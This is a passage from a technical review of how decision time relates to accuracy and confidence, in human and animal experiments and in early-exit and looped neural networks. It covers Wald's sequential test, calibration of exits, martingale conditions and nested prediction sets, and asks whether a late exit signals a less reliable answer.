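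The cue can also mislead in the other direction, because a short decision time may come from noisy evidence and not from an easy case. Zylberberg, Fetsch and Shadlen (2016), in *The influence of evidence volatility on choice, reaction time and confidence*, varied the motion strength randomly from frame to frame while keeping its average the same. This made the evidence noisier, and noise carries an accumulating total to one threshold or the other sooner. For example, the drift-diffusion formulas show that with a weak drift of 0.02 per step and a bound of 6, doubling the variance of each step from 0.96 to 1.92 halves the mean decision time, from 37 steps to 19, but lowers accuracy only from 0.56 to 0.53. The people and monkeys in the experiment also answered faster, and more confidently, when the motion was noisier, over a range of displays where their accuracy barely changed and, if anything,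 got slightly worse.

### How confidence can vary at a fixed threshold

Yeung and Summerfield pointed out that a fixed threshold seems to imply equal confidence in every choice, which is not what people report. Some researchers have responded by replacing the single running total with a race between two totals, one for each answer. The winner is always at its threshold, but confidence can depend on how far behind the loser is. Kiani and colleagues used a model of this kind, in which the probability of being right also depends on elapsed time.

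Others kept the single total and pointed out that what a person sees in the last fraction of a second comes too late to influence the choice but can still influence confidence. Timothy Pleskac and Jerome Busemeyer combined this late evidence with a drift that varies from trial to trial. In their model, slower answers are less confident, but the drop in confidence is smaller than in their data.

Calder-Travis, Charles and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Confidence in Optimal Decisions*, also kept the single total and the late evidence, but assumed that people discount the evidence according to how long it took to arrive. Confidence then rises and falls with

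X / (1 − γ + γt),

where X is the accumulated evidence for the chosen answer, t is the time spent accumulating it, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the strength of the time penalty. Suppose a person has collected 10 units of evidence. With γ = 0.5, the formula gives 10 if this took one second and 5 if it took three. The slower accumulation suggests a harder case, which is the mixed-difficulty argument applied by a person to a single decision of their own. Someone who believes that all cases are equally hard has γ = 0 and ignores time.

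Calder-Travis and colleagues tested this with data from 48 people who judged which of two flickering arrays contained more dots on average. They compared ten versions of the model, some with thresholds that fall over time and some with a drift that varies, on more than 30,000 confidence reports. Accumulated evidence with a time penalty fit the reports best, but the best-fitting γ was not the one that a person with perfect knowledge of the task would use. This is not surprising, because the participants received no feedback after each trial and so had little chance to learn how much the difficulty varied. *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence* likewise attributes the gap between monkeys' confidence and their accuracy, in a task with a sure reward, to the monkeys' incomplete knowledge.

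The mismatch is only in the strength of the time penalty. Calder-Travis and colleagues used only the order of each person's confidence ratings, so their analysis does not measure whether people who say they are 80 percent sure are right 80 percent of the time.

They also explain why confidence can either rise or fall with decision time. People asked to put accuracy before speed raise their thresholds, and their answers become slower, more accurate and more confident. Within either set of instructions, however, slower answers are less confident. Pooling the two sets of data can therefore produce a positive or negative relation between time and confidence, as can pooling the records of two systems with different thresholds.

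Hellmann, Zehetleitner and Rausch (2024), in *Confidence Is Influenced by Evidence Accumulation Time in Dynamical Decision Models*, tested a similar idea on four earlier experiments. They divided the evidence by a power of time, t^λ, so that time has no effect when λ = 0. Their evidence term also includes an impression of how clearly the person saw the stimulus. Adding time improved the fit in three of the experiments. The fourth was inconclusive. Of its 20 participants, the full model fitted eight best, the same model without time fitted six best, and two simpler models fitted the rest best. Without the impression of clarity, adding time clearly improved the fit in only two of the four experiments. People seem able to use elapsed time to judge their own answers, but not everyone does so, or not in every task.

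The alternative is to drop the fixed threshold. Lee, Daunizeau and Pezzulo (2023), in *Evidence or Confidence*, propose that people deliberate until they reach a target level of confidence, and that they lower the target as deliberation continues. Later answers are then less confident because the target has fallen. In recordings from monkeys that chose when to answer, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, found that neurons in the parietal cortex carried information about whether the choice was correct shortly before the monkey reported it. So the state of the brain at the moment of choice varies from trial to trial, whereas the simplest fixed-threshold account predicts that it is always the same.

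### Rats that did better when they waited

All of these accounts were built for decision-makers whose slower answers are less reliable. *Speed and accuracy in a visual motion discrimination task* (Reinagel, Mankin and Calhoun, 2012), a preliminary report on two rats, found that slower answers were more accurate at any given motion strength. The rats watched moving dots for as long as they liked, then licked a port on the left or right to answer. Answers given within 200 milliseconds were no better than chance, while one rat was always right on the strongest motion when it took more than half a second. A rat that sometimes guesses before looking properly will produce this pattern, much as an arbitrary head start toward one answer produces fast errors in the diffusion model.

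The rats did take longer over weak motion, but only 19 percent longer in the example that Reinagel and colleagues give. Their decision times also reflected how much a correct answer was worth. The reward grew with each correct answer in a row, and the rats slowed down after a winning streak even though the motion was no harder to see.

### Professional chess

Judging dots on a screen is very different from making decisions for a living. In *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022) analyzed 80,359 moves from 1,592 tournament games between players of grandmaster strength. They excluded each player's first fifteen moves, which professionals often know by heart, and used the chess engine Stockfish to find the best move in every position.

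A player's chance of finding the engine's move was 2.3 percentage points lower for each extra minute of thought. This compares moves by the same player in the same game, so the drop can't be explained by weaker players being slower. Part of it is due to difficulty that the engine can measure. Players thought longer and missed the best move more often when the position was complex or the best two moves were close in value. After Sunde and colleagues controlled for both factors and for the time left on the clock, the drop was still 1.6 points per minute. Move time therefore contains information about errors that these measures of difficulty do not.

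Sunde and colleagues describe three influences on the relation between time and quality in chess. More thought brings more information, which improves the move. But players stop early when the signals they get are strong, and also when they understand the position quickly. These two selection effects leave the hard positions among the slow moves, and in the data they outweigh the benefit of thinking, so slower moves are worse on average even though thinking helps. There is some support for this reading in the finding that, among moves that took equally long, players with more time left did slightly better, so time pressure seems to hurt. Forcing grandmasters to move faster would probably lower the quality of their play, although their fast moves are their best ones.

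One reservation is that the measure of quality counts the second-best move as a failure even if it is almost as good as the best, and such close choices also take longer. The main result held, however, when Sunde and colleagues instead measured how much worse the chosen move was than the best one.

### The 10-to-12-second rule for eyewitnesses

If slow answers are usually worse, a fixed time limit could identify the ones to distrust. Psychologists have tried this with eyewitnesses who pick a suspect out of a lineup. David Dunning and Scott Perretta proposed in 2002 that accurate identifications come within 10 to 12 seconds, a rule police could apply by timing each witness. In their four studies, witnesses who were faster than that were right nearly 90 percent of the time, and slower ones about half the time.

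Nathan Weber and colleagues tested the rule in 2004 on more than 3,000 participants in lineup experiments. Accurate identifications were again faster than inaccurate ones. But the time boundary that best separated them ranged from 5 seconds in one experiment to 29 seconds in another, and even the best boundary often separated them poorly. An investigator using a 12-second limit would doubt many accurate witnesses in the slow experiments and trust many inaccurate ones in the fast experiments.

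Later work added the witness's own stated confidence. In a 2009 field study by Melanie Sauerland and Siegfried Sporer, passers-by tried to identify a person who had asked them for directions. Those who chose somebody within about 6 seconds and were at least 90 percent confident were highly accurate, and the two signals together predicted accuracy better than either alone. But many witnesses were fast but unsure or slow but confident, and the combined rule does not cover them. The best time boundary had also changed again, to roughly half the one Dunning and Perretta had proposed.

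An operator can therefore reasonably start by guessing that a new system's slower decisions are less reliable, and drop that guess if the system turns out to behave like the two rats. The cut-off time has to come from past cases of the same task, because it differed even among experiments that all used lineups.

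## Do Wald's guarantees hold for a neural network that stops early?

Wald's test guarantees a limit on its error rate, and this limit can carry over to a neural network that stops as soon as its confidence reaches 0.95, because Wald's argument does not require independent observations. However, the network's stated odds must be the true odds given everything it has computed so far, which ordinary training and calibration do not ensure.

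### How a network stops early

A deep network is a chain of layers. The first layer turns the input x into a list of numbers h₁, the second turns h₁ into h₂, and so on until the last layer produces an answer. Scardapane, Scarpiniti and colleagues (2020), in *Why should we add early exits to neural networks?*, describe how developers let such a network stop sooner. They attach small classifiers, called exits, to some of the intermediate layers. The exit at layer i reads hᵢ and gives a probability for each possible answer:

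yᵢ = cᵢ(hᵢ)

Developers can train the exits together with the rest of the network, or train the network first, then freeze it and fit the exits. Easy inputs often need only a few layers. Sometimes the deeper layers turn a right answer into a wrong one, a problem known as overthinking.

The network also needs a rule for when to stop, and *A Survey of Early Exit Deep Neural Networks in NLP* (Bajpai and Hanawal, 2025) lists several. The simplest stops at the first exit whose highest probability passes a threshold. Another stops when the entropy, −Σ p log p, is low, which happens when the probability is concentrated on a few answers. If the top answer has probability 0.7, the entropy is 0.61 when a single rival has the other 0.3, and 0.94 when three rivals have 0.1 each. An entropy rule would therefore stop more readily in the first case, even though the top answer has a stronger rival there.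 A third kind ignores confidence and stops when several exits in a row give the same answer.

Other networks learn when to stop. In Alex Graves's adaptive computation time (2016), a small halting unit produces a number between 0 and 1 at each step, and the network stops when these numbers add up to nearly 1. Training penalizes extra steps, so the network learns to stop when more steps would not be worth the penalty. PonderNet, which Andrea Banino, Jan Balaguer and Charles Blundell introduced in 2021, treats λₙ as the probability of halting at step n if the network has not halted before. With λ₁ = 0.2 and λ₂ = 0.5, the network halts at step 1 with probability 0.2 and at step 2 with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. PALBERT, one of the language models in Bajpai and Hanawal's survey, learns a distribution of this kind over its layers and stops once the cumulative probability passes a threshold. A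 threshold on these probabilities puts no limit on errors, because they are probabilities of stopping, not of being right.

Looped networks can use all of these rules too. The one that Song and colleagues built, for instance, stops at a confidence threshold.

### More computation on the same input

Each toss of Wald's coin adds information that earlier tosses did not contain. An early-exit network receives the whole image or document at the start, and each layer works only from the previous layer's output. In information-theoretic terms, the output of layer 12 (h₁₂) therefore cannot contain any information about the right answer that the output of layer 1 (h₁) lacks.

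The later layers do more computation on information the network already has, rearranging it until a small classifier can read off the answer. Similarly, the number 1,591 already determines whether it is prime, but most people would have to try several divisors before they found 37 × 43.

Wald's mathematics still applies from the viewpoint of an outside observer who sees the exits' outputs one after another. This observer learns something new at each exit, so the outputs z₁, z₂, … can replace the coin tosses. The probabilities are then over the inputs the network might receive, such as how often, among all pictures of cats, exit 1 produces z₁ and exit 2 then produces z₂. These outputs depend heavily on one another because exit 2 builds on the same early layers as exit 1.

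### What independence does in Wald's test

This dependence does not void Wald's error bound, though people often conclude that it does. Ebihara, Miyagawa and colleagues (2020) point out in *Sequential Density Ratio Estimation for Simultaneous Optimization of Speed and Accuracy* that Wald needed independence only to ensure that the test ends after finitely many steps and to make the likelihood ratio easy to calculate.

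To see why the bound survives, suppose that a network has to tell cats from dogs. The joint likelihood ratio of the outputs so far is

Λₜ = p(z₁, …, zₜ | cat) / p(z₁, …, zₜ | dog),

and the test answers "cat" when Λₜ reaches U. The counting argument that gave the bound for the coin works here too. Every sequence of outputs that leads to this answer is at least U times as probable for cats as for dogs, and no step in the argument multiplies the probabilities of separate observations.

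The martingale proof survives as well. At step t, the ratio changes by the factor

p(zₜ | z₁, …, zₜ₋₁, cat) / p(zₜ | z₁, …, zₜ₋₁, dog).

We calculate the expected factor when the picture shows a dog by weighting each possible value by its probability for dogs. The weights cancel the denominators and leave the probabilities for cats, which add up to 1. The ratio is therefore still a martingale, and Ville's inequality still limits how often it reaches a high threshold by chance.

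Multiplying the odds from separate observations is not valid when the observations are correlated. Suppose that cats and dogs are equally common, and that each of five exits, taken alone, gives odds of 2 to 1 for "cat". If the exits were independent, the combined odds after each exit would be 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 to 1, and the last of these is a probability of 97 percent. Wald's formula sets a threshold of 19 for 5 percent errors, so the test would stop at exit 5. But if the exits all repeat the same output, the later ones add no evidence. The true odds are then still 2 to 1, and the answer is wrong one time in three.

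A test that used the true joint ratio would not have made this mistake. Its ratio would have stayed at 2, far below 19, until the network ran out of layers. The error bound would have held, but the test would never have reached a decision, a problem that independence rules out. Wald and Wolfowitz's proof that no test is faster on average also assumes independence, though Ebihara and colleagues cite later work by Alexander Tartakovsky and others showing that the test is at least asymptotically optimal for dependent data.

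Exit depth would not be a useful confidence signal even in a network that met Wald's conditions perfectly. If every case stopped exactly at one of two symmetric thresholds, accuracy would be the same whether a case stopped early or late, as it was for the coin.

### Calibrated exits and the inputs that reach them

Most early-exit networks use only the current exit's probability instead of multiplying odds across exits, which avoids counting the same evidence twice. Calibrating each exit separately may still not be enough.

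Suppose exit 2 assigns a confidence of 0.9 to 100 test inputs and gets 90 of them right. It looks perfectly calibrated. In operation, however, exit 1 answers 80 of these inputs before they reach exit 2.

| Inputs | Number | Exit 2 right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered at exit 1 | 80 | 78 | 0.975 |
| Passed on to exit 2 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 |
| All | 100 | 90 | 0.90 |

Exit 2 is right on only 60 percent of the inputs it answers, although its stated confidence is 0.9. It would have done very well on the other 80, but exit 1 had already answered those. An operator who knew this could use exit depth to correct the stated confidence.

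Aperstein and Apartsin (2025), in *CalexNet*, identify this error in the usual way of setting exit thresholds. That method calibrates every exit on the full validation set, which makes later exits look more precise than they are. In their image classifiers, a few easy categories accounted for most of the early exits, while many harder categories went through to the end. They set each exit's thresholds using only the validation inputs that reach it, and they also give those inputs more weight in training. But the inputs that reach exit 2 depend on the threshold at exit 1, so a developer who changes the first threshold must recalibrate every later exit. Late exits also have few inputs to calibrate on. With only 20, an observed accuracy of 60 percent has a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

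Habib and Shihab (2026), in *Selection-Safe Conformal Early Exit*, describe a worst case for this problem. They work with *prediction sets*, which are lists of answers meant to contain the right one with at least a chosen probability, such as 90 percent. Conformal prediction uses past cases with known answers to decide which answers to include. In their example, there are two possible answers, A and B, and A is always right. Each exit returns B alone on its own tenth of the inputs and both answers on the rest, so its list contains the right answer 90 percent of the time. But if the network stops at the first exit that returns a single answer, it stops only when that exit is wrong. The tenths do not overlap, so with five exits the returned list misses the right answer half the time.

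Real networks do better than that. Habib and Shihab tried the naive method with two language models on four text-classification tasks. On average, the lists contained the right answer 81.4 percent of the time, below the target of 90 percent.

### The martingale condition

For the guarantee to hold at whichever exit the network uses, each probability must take account of everything that came before it, including the fact that the earlier exits did not stop. For any answer y, we need

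pₜ(y) = P(the right answer is y | Fₜ),

where Fₜ is the record of all outputs up to exit t. The record only grows: F₂ contains F₁ and more. Probabilities of this kind form a martingale, so that

E[ pₜ₊₁(y) | Fₜ ] = pₜ(y).

If the network could predict at exit 1 that exit 2 would raise the probability of "cat", it should have raised the probability already.

Under this condition, the choice of when to stop does not make the probabilities wrong, because whether the network stops at exit t depends only on Fₜ, and pₜ is correct given Fₜ. So among the answers given at exit t with a probability of 0.9, 90 percent are right, whatever the stopping rule. Exit 2 in the table fails the condition because it gives 0.9 to all 100 inputs. If it had used what happened at exit 1, it would have given 0.975 to the first 80 and 0.60 to the other 20.

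The network must satisfy the martingale equation, and its final probabilities must also match how often each label is correct, given the whole record. A network that gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 at every exit, whatever the picture, satisfies the equation but may still be wrong most of the time.

The equation also has to be applied to the probability of one fixed answer, because the highest probability tends to rise even in an ideal network. Suppose exit 1 gives "cat" and "dog" 0.5 each, and exit 2 will give one of them 0.8 and the other 0.2, with both outcomes equally likely. The average for "cat" stays at 0.5, as the equation requires, while the highest probability rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Rising confidence from one exit to the next therefore doesn't mean that something is wrong.

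Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks*, arrive at a closely related condition. They treat each exit as sorting inputs into groups and giving every input in a group the same probabilities. An exit is calibrated if these probabilities match how often each answer is right in that group. Calibration allows very coarse groups, even a single group for all inputs. They therefore also require each exit to split the groups of the exit before it, so that inputs separated at one exit stay separated at the next. Each calibrated exit then improves on the one before, on average, by exactly the information the new split provides about the right answer.

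They also prove that if a network had perfect probabilities at every exit, all its exits would be identical and the later ones would be useless. A useful early-exit network therefore has to be imperfect in a different way at each exit. The groups are also an abstraction, and Kubaty and colleagues describe measuring how fine they are as nearly impossible for inputs as complex as images.

Their own alternative to calibration could make a late exit a poor reason to defer to a reviewer. They train a small add-on to stop the network if the current answer is right or if no later exit would get it right either, because in both cases more computation would be a waste. On a standard set of images with 100 categories, at a quarter of the full computation, the network with this add-on was 73.3 percent accurate, compared with 71.9 percent for a calibrated network, although its average calibration error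 was higher (0.15 versus 0.02). If the add-on worked perfectly, every input that no exit could classify correctly would leave at exit 1, and every other input would stay until some exit got it right. All the errors would then be at the first exit, and a reviewer who checked the late answers would find none.

### Testing for a martingale

It is easier to find violations of the martingale condition than to confirm it. If the condition holds, the current probability cannot predict the direction of the next change. *Martingale Score* (2025) turns this into a test for language models. It takes a model's probability for some claim before and after the model reasons about it, either alone or in a debate with a copy of itself, and fits a line to the changes:

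change in probability = β₀ + β₁ × earlier probability.

The slope β₁ should be zero on average. A positive slope means the model tends to move further in the direction it already leaned, which the paper calls belief entrenchment. The test doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so an operator could run it on unlabeled cases.

The same regression would flag exit 2 in the table. Suppose exit 1 had assigned its answer a probability of 0.95 on the 80 inputs it kept and 0.60 on the 20 it passed on, and exit 2 assigns that same answer 0.9 on all 100. The changes are −0.05 and +0.30, so the slope is −1. A negative slope means the later exit has discarded information the earlier one had.

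*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) tests a different consequence. Suppose a language model is given 20 coin tosses, assigns heads a probability of 0.7 on the next toss, and then generates continuations of the series. If its predictions form a martingale, heads should also come up 70 percent of the time at the fiftieth toss of those continuations, because the model has received no outside information in the meantime. The paper checks for this agreement and for a second kind that involves pairs of data points, and its experiments found deviations from the martingale property.

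*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the idea to a model's successive answers to one question. The model's probabilities for the possible answers should not drift in a predictable direction as its own earlier answers accumulate. If they form a martingale, they converge to a limit, which the paper treats as the model's final belief. That stable belief may still be wrong, as with the network that always gives "cat" a probability of 0.9.

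All three tests apply to the outputs of language models, not to exits inside a network, where the table's selection effect arises. The most direct check for exits is to take labeled inputs that exit 2 answers with 0.9 confidence, group them by exit 1's output, and see whether exit 2 is right 90 percent of the time in each group.

### Learning the joint likelihood ratio

Ebihara and colleagues try to meet Wald's requirement by training a network to estimate the joint ratio itself. Their method, SPRT-TANDEM, classifies videos frame by frame and allows each frame to depend on a chosen number of earlier ones. If each frame depends only on the one before and the two classes are equally common, the formula is

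log Λₜ = Σₛ₌₂ᵗ log O(xₛ₋₁, xₛ) − Σₛ₌₃ᵗ log O(xₛ₋₁),

where O is the odds that the network gives for the first class after seeing only the frames in parentheses. The first sum counts most frames twice, since each belongs to two pairs, and the second sum takes the extra count away again. We can try this on the five exits that repeat one another. Each pair is worth 2 to 1, and so is each single output, so the formula gives 4 log 2 − 3 log 2 = log 2. The odds are 2 to 1, as they should be. Treating the outputs as independent would have given 5 log 2, or 32 to 1.

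One test used videos of handwritten digits that start out buried in noise and gradually clear over 20 frames. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones. Modeling the dependence between frames helped most when the network decided early. With an average of two frames per video, the version that assumed the frames were independent was right 92.4 percent of the time, and the version that allowed for dependence on all earlier frames was right 94.3 percent of the time. With an average of ten frames, both reached 99.5 percent.

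Each average time comes from a different threshold, so we can't tell from these figures whether late answers are better or worse than early ones at any single threshold. Ebihara and colleagues also forced a verdict on videos that ended without one, as in the coin test with a deadline.

The error bound applies to the true ratio, but the network only estimates that ratio. If the network overstated the logarithm of the ratio by a factor of two, stated odds of 19 to 1 would correspond to true odds of about 4.4 to 1, and the error rate would be 19 percent instead of 5. In *The Power of Log-Sum-Exp*, Miyagawa and Ebihara (2021) acknowledge that nobody had proved that the original training method leads to the true ratio. They introduced a new method for any number of classes, in which the network stops only when one answer leads every other by a set margin. They proved that, under some technical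 conditions, its estimates approach the true ratios as the training set grows. On four video datasets, two of noisy digits and two of human actions, the new method made fewer errors than the alternatives for the same average number of frames, especially early on.

The proof does not bound the error in the estimates for a training set of a given size, so an operator cannot use it to derive a limit on the error rate. Both methods were also designed for videos, in which every frame is a new observation. A developer could in principle feed them the successive outputs of a network's exits instead, but the learned ratio would have to account for how much those outputs repeat one another.

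### Nested prediction sets

*Early-Exit Neural Networks with Nested Prediction Sets* (Jazbec, Forré and colleagues, 2023) uses a martingale more directly. An answer that one exit rules out can reappear in the next exit's prediction set, in which case a user who acted on the first set acted too soon. The paper aims to produce sets that can only shrink from one exit to the next, with a high probability that the right answer is in all of them.

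For each possible answer y, they calculate a running product over the exits:

Rₜ(y) = Πₗ₌₁ᵗ pₗ(y | x, D) / p(y | x, Wₗ)

The numerator is the probability that exit l gives y after training on the data D, averaged over the plausible values of the exit's weights. The denominator is the probability of y under one random draw Wₗ of those weights. The method drops an answer from the list when its product passes 1/α, which is 20 for a 5 percent error rate.

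For the right answer, this product can be an exact martingale with a starting value of 1, but only if the weights come from the distribution that results from adding the new input *and its right answer* to the training data. By Bayes' rule, this distribution favors weights in proportion to the probability they assign to the right answer. That cancels the denominator, so the expected factor at each exit is 1, as it was for the coin. By Ville's inequality, the right answer then has at most a 5 percent chance of ever leaving the list.

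Of course, anyone who knew the right answer would not need the network. Jazbec and colleagues therefore draw the weights from the distribution based on the training data alone. The chance of losing the right answer at some point is then at most

α + √(1 − e^(−K)),

where K adds up, over the exits, how much the distribution of weights would have changed if training had included the new case (its Kullback–Leibler divergence). With a large training set and an ordinary input, one more case should hardly matter. But the bound grows quickly. For α = 0.05 and five exits, a divergence of 0.001 per exit raises it to 12 percent, and a divergence of 0.01 raises it to 27 percent. The operator cannot calculate K for a new input either, because that also requires the right answer.

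When the approximation is poor, as it may be for an input unlike the training data, the list should eventually become empty, and an operator could treat an empty list as a reason for review. But the list gets short before it empties, and a short list looks like high confidence. A network that stops at the first short list might stop just before the empty list that could have prompted a review.

Habib and Shihab obtain nested lists without a martingale. In their basic version, an answer leaves the list for good once any exit gives it a probability below a cutoff. They choose the cutoff so that in 90 percent of past cases, the right answer's probability never falls below it. The final list then contains the right answer at least 90 percent of the time for new inputs of the same kind. Every earlier list includes everything on the final one, so the same guarantee holds wherever the network stops.

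In the text-classification experiments, these lists contained the right answer 90.1 percent of the time and took 71 percent of the full running time. Jazbec and colleagues' method reached 91.1 percent at 76 percent of the running time. The naive method took only 51 percent of the running time but reached only 81.4 percent, so part of its speed came from stopping too early.

The repair works less well when there are many possible answers. For language models that choose the next token from their whole vocabulary, the lists averaged more than 7,000 entries, and nearly all cases ran through every layer. Like Ringel and colleagues' error target, the guarantee also holds only on average over all inputs. If four in five cases stop early, the lists could include the right answer for 97 percent of early cases but only 62 percent of late ones and still meet the 90 percent target.

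### Networks that accumulate noisy evidence

Some neural networks work more like models of human decisions. RTNet, which Rafiei, Shekhar and Rahnev present in *The neural network RTNet exhibits the signatures of human perceptual decision-making*, processes the same image repeatedly. Each time, it draws a new random set of connection weights from a distribution learned in training. It adds up the evidence for each possible answer and stops when one total reaches a threshold, as in psychologists' race models.

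Rafiei and colleagues compared RTNet with 60 people who identified noisy images of the digits 1 to 8. Each person made 960 decisions and was told to prioritize either speed or accuracy. The researchers set a ceiling for the models by measuring how well the average of the other 59 people predicted each person's results across images. RTNet's predictions reached 62.5 percent of this ceiling for accuracy, 79.6 percent for response time and 64.8 percent for confidence. MSDNet, a standard early-exit network, reached 16.1, 50 and 51.3 percent.

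RTNet was also slower on its errors than on its correct answers, like the people in the experiment. MSDNet was faster on its errors, most of which came from the early layers. An operator who assumed that exit depth works like human response time would have sent MSDNet's late answers to the reviewer and missed most of its errors.

RTNet's passes over a given image are independent draws, so it is closer to Wald's coin than an ordinary early-exit network is. But the noise comes from the network's weights, and the image stays the same. If most weight settings make a badly written 3 look like an 8, further passes will increase RTNet's confidence that it is an 8. Repeated sampling from a language model has the same limitation. RTNet's threshold also doesn't guarantee a particular error rate. Rafiei and colleagues adjusted it until the network's accuracy matched that of the human participants.

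Cheng, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *RTify*, add a decision process to a trained, frozen recurrent network. A small learned function turns the network's state at each time step into an amount of evidence, and the network answers when the running total passes a learned threshold. They train the function and threshold either by fitting the stopping times to human response times or, without human data, by penalizing the network for taking too long, much as adaptive computation time does.

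They tested both versions on judging moving dots and recognizing objects in natural images. Both matched human response times better than the earlier methods tested, including one that stopped the network when its entropy reached a threshold. Human-like response times thus emerged even when the network had only learned to balance speed against accuracy. Training does not require the running total to be a likelihood ratio in either version, so reaching the threshold does not imply any particular odds of being right.

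## Does a later exit mean a less reliable answer?

In the one looped network whose published figures let us check, answers given at later loops are less reliable than those given at the first. By contrast, MSDNet, the early-exit image classifier that Rafiei and colleagues compared with people, exits sooner on its errors than on its correct answers. We don't know whether later answers are less reliable in most other networks, because researchers usually report each exit's accuracy on all inputs rather than on only the inputs that stop there.

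### Accuracy at a depth and accuracy at an exit

Researchers measure accuracy at a given depth by forcing every input to stop there. The curve a(t) is the accuracy on only those inputs that the stopping rule stopped at step t. It can fall with depth while forced accuracy rises, because mostly hard inputs reach the later exits. In the earlier two-exit example, exit 2 was right on 90 percent of all inputs but only 60 percent of those that reached it.

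*Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) describes a system that glances at a whole image and then looks at up to four close-up crops. When forced to answer after one crop, it classified 79.7 percent of images from the ImageNet photo collection correctly, rising to 81.1, 81.8 and 82.0 percent after two, three and four crops. With early stopping at one threshold, it used 1.7 crops on average and got 81.4 percent right. Because these figures are averages, we can't tell from them whether the system was wrong more often on images that needed four crops than on those that needed one. Li and colleagues warn that the accuracy of the returned answers has to be measured at the exits the system selects, but they report it only for all exits together.

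### The LEV experiments

Song and colleagues come closer with their LEV models, which they built from three looped language models with 1.4, 2.6 and 3 billion parameters. The two smaller models run their layers up to four times and the largest up to twice. After every loop, the model assigns a probability to each answer option. Training rewards correct probabilities at every loop, so the early answers are usable too.

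Extra loops helped mostly on hard questions. On the benchmark with three difficulty levels, the 2.6-billion model's accuracy rose from 63.2 percent when it was forced to stop after one loop to 76.2 percent when it was forced to run four. Under its own stopping rule, it averaged from 1.2 loops on easy questions to 3.0 on hard ones. When it always ran four loops, it got 100 percent of the easy questions right, 90.3 percent of the standard ones and 56.8 percent of the hard ones. The groups that took longer also had more errors, as we would expect if later exits are less reliable.

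Exit depth is a less reliable guide to accuracy when comparing questions from different sources. In a second test, the model used 79 percent of the full computation on new problem types close to its training range and got 69.8 percent right. On seven datasets further from its training data, it used 75 percent and got 56.8 percent right. An operator comparing the two sets by exit depth would have trusted the answers to the second set slightly more, even though they were less accurate.

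Song and colleagues report accuracy only for the first exit. These figures come from a simpler rule, which stops the 2.6-billion-parameter model once its highest probability reaches 0.81. The table shows the accuracy of its one-loop answers and two AUROC values for its confidence after one loop.

| Questions | Stated confidence of those that stopped | Share of those right | AUROC, right from wrong | AUROC, fixable errors from other errors |
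|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used to set the threshold | 95.3% | 94.8% | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Other questions from training sources | 95.5% | 94.7% | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| New sources | 93.3% | 78.9% | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| New skill templates | 88.8% | 81.6% | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| LevBench, built for the study | 93.0% | 88.2% | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Fourteen datasets never trained on | 90.0% | 77.1% | 0.70 | 0.49 |

On the last two sets combined, the same rule got 64.2 percent of all questions right. In both sets, accuracy was much higher than that on questions that stopped after one loop, so it must have been below 64.2 percent on the rest. Accuracy therefore falls after the first loop, but whether it keeps falling from the second loop to the fourth is unknown.

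The last column covers only answers that were wrong after one loop. Some of these become right if the model runs all its loops, and others stay wrong. Confidence barely separates the two groups, with an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.61, and more training data didn't help. So low confidence after one loop is a fair sign that an answer is wrong, but it says little about whether more computation would correct it. This is a bigger problem for a stopping rule than for a reviewer, who may be able to correct both kinds of error.

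### What a stopping rule is trained to predict

After each loop, LEV's stopping rule uses a small statistical model to estimate the chance that the current answer matches the one the network would give after its last loop. It does not estimate whether the current answer is correct. The model's inputs include the highest probability, its lead over the second-highest, and whether the answer has just changed. The stopping threshold is the lowest one at which at least 98 percent of the answers match the final one.

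Song and colleagues made this choice because thresholds tuned for correctness need labeled questions. A threshold that works on one source can also let through many errors on another, as the table shows. The network's final answer is available for any question, so an operator can fit the rule on unlabeled requests from the system's current traffic. On the held-out questions, the rule saved 15 to 24 percent of the computation and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy.

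The LEV rule had only a small advantage over a fixed mix of depths that ignored the questions, such as giving half of them two loops and the other half three, with the same total computation. It beat this mix by 0.5 points with the 1.4-billion-parameter model and by 0.2 points with the 2.6-billion-parameter model. A version trained to predict correctness fell 0.8 and 0.5 points below the mix. With the 3-billion-parameter model, both versions beat the mix. Most of the benefit came from setting the threshold on the new requests. An ordinary confidence threshold set the same way came within 0.2 points of the full rule.

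The choice of target also changes where the errors occur. Suppose a network with four loops answers a question with two options, and each stopping rule predicts its target perfectly.

| Answers after loops 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Stops when the answer is right | Stops when the answer matches loop 4 |
|---|---|---|
| right, right, right, right | loop 1, right | loop 1, right |
| wrong, wrong, right, right | loop 3, right | loop 3, right |
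| right, wrong, wrong, wrong | loop 1, right | loop 2, wrong |
| wrong, wrong, wrong, wrong | loop 4, wrong | loop 1, wrong |

If a perfect rule predicts correctness, every wrong answer exits at the last loop, so a reviewer should check the late answers. If it predicts whether more loops would change the answer, a question that the network gets wrong in the same way every time exits at the first loop, and a late exit means that the answer took a while to settle. Real rules are far from perfect, and hard questions tend to settle late, so LEV's late answers are probably still less reliable. But an early exit means only that more loops wouldn't change the answer, and the 2.6-billion-parameter model's final answer was wrong on about a third of the held-out questions.

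Li and colleagues train their rule to stop when the answer is right and its confidence is at least 0.7, which should push errors toward the last crop. But Kubaty and colleagues train an add-on to stop on hopeless inputs, which should push errors toward the first exit. An operator therefore needs to know how a system's stopping rule was trained before using exit depth to judge reliability.

### Halting gates that change what they time

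Some looped networks learn when to stop while they learn the task. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, examined networks with a halting gate of the PonderNet type, which produces a probability qₜ(x) of stopping input x at loop t. Training minimizes

Σₜ qₜ(x) · ℓₜ(x) + a penalty on unusual stopping distributions,

where ℓₜ(x) is the error of the answer after loop t. The stopping probabilities thus also decide how much each loop's errors count in training. If the gate gives the first loop a probability of 0.9 on some input, all the later loops together have a weight of 0.1, and training does little to improve their answers to inputs like it. The gate is supposed to time a computation, but it also shapes that computation.

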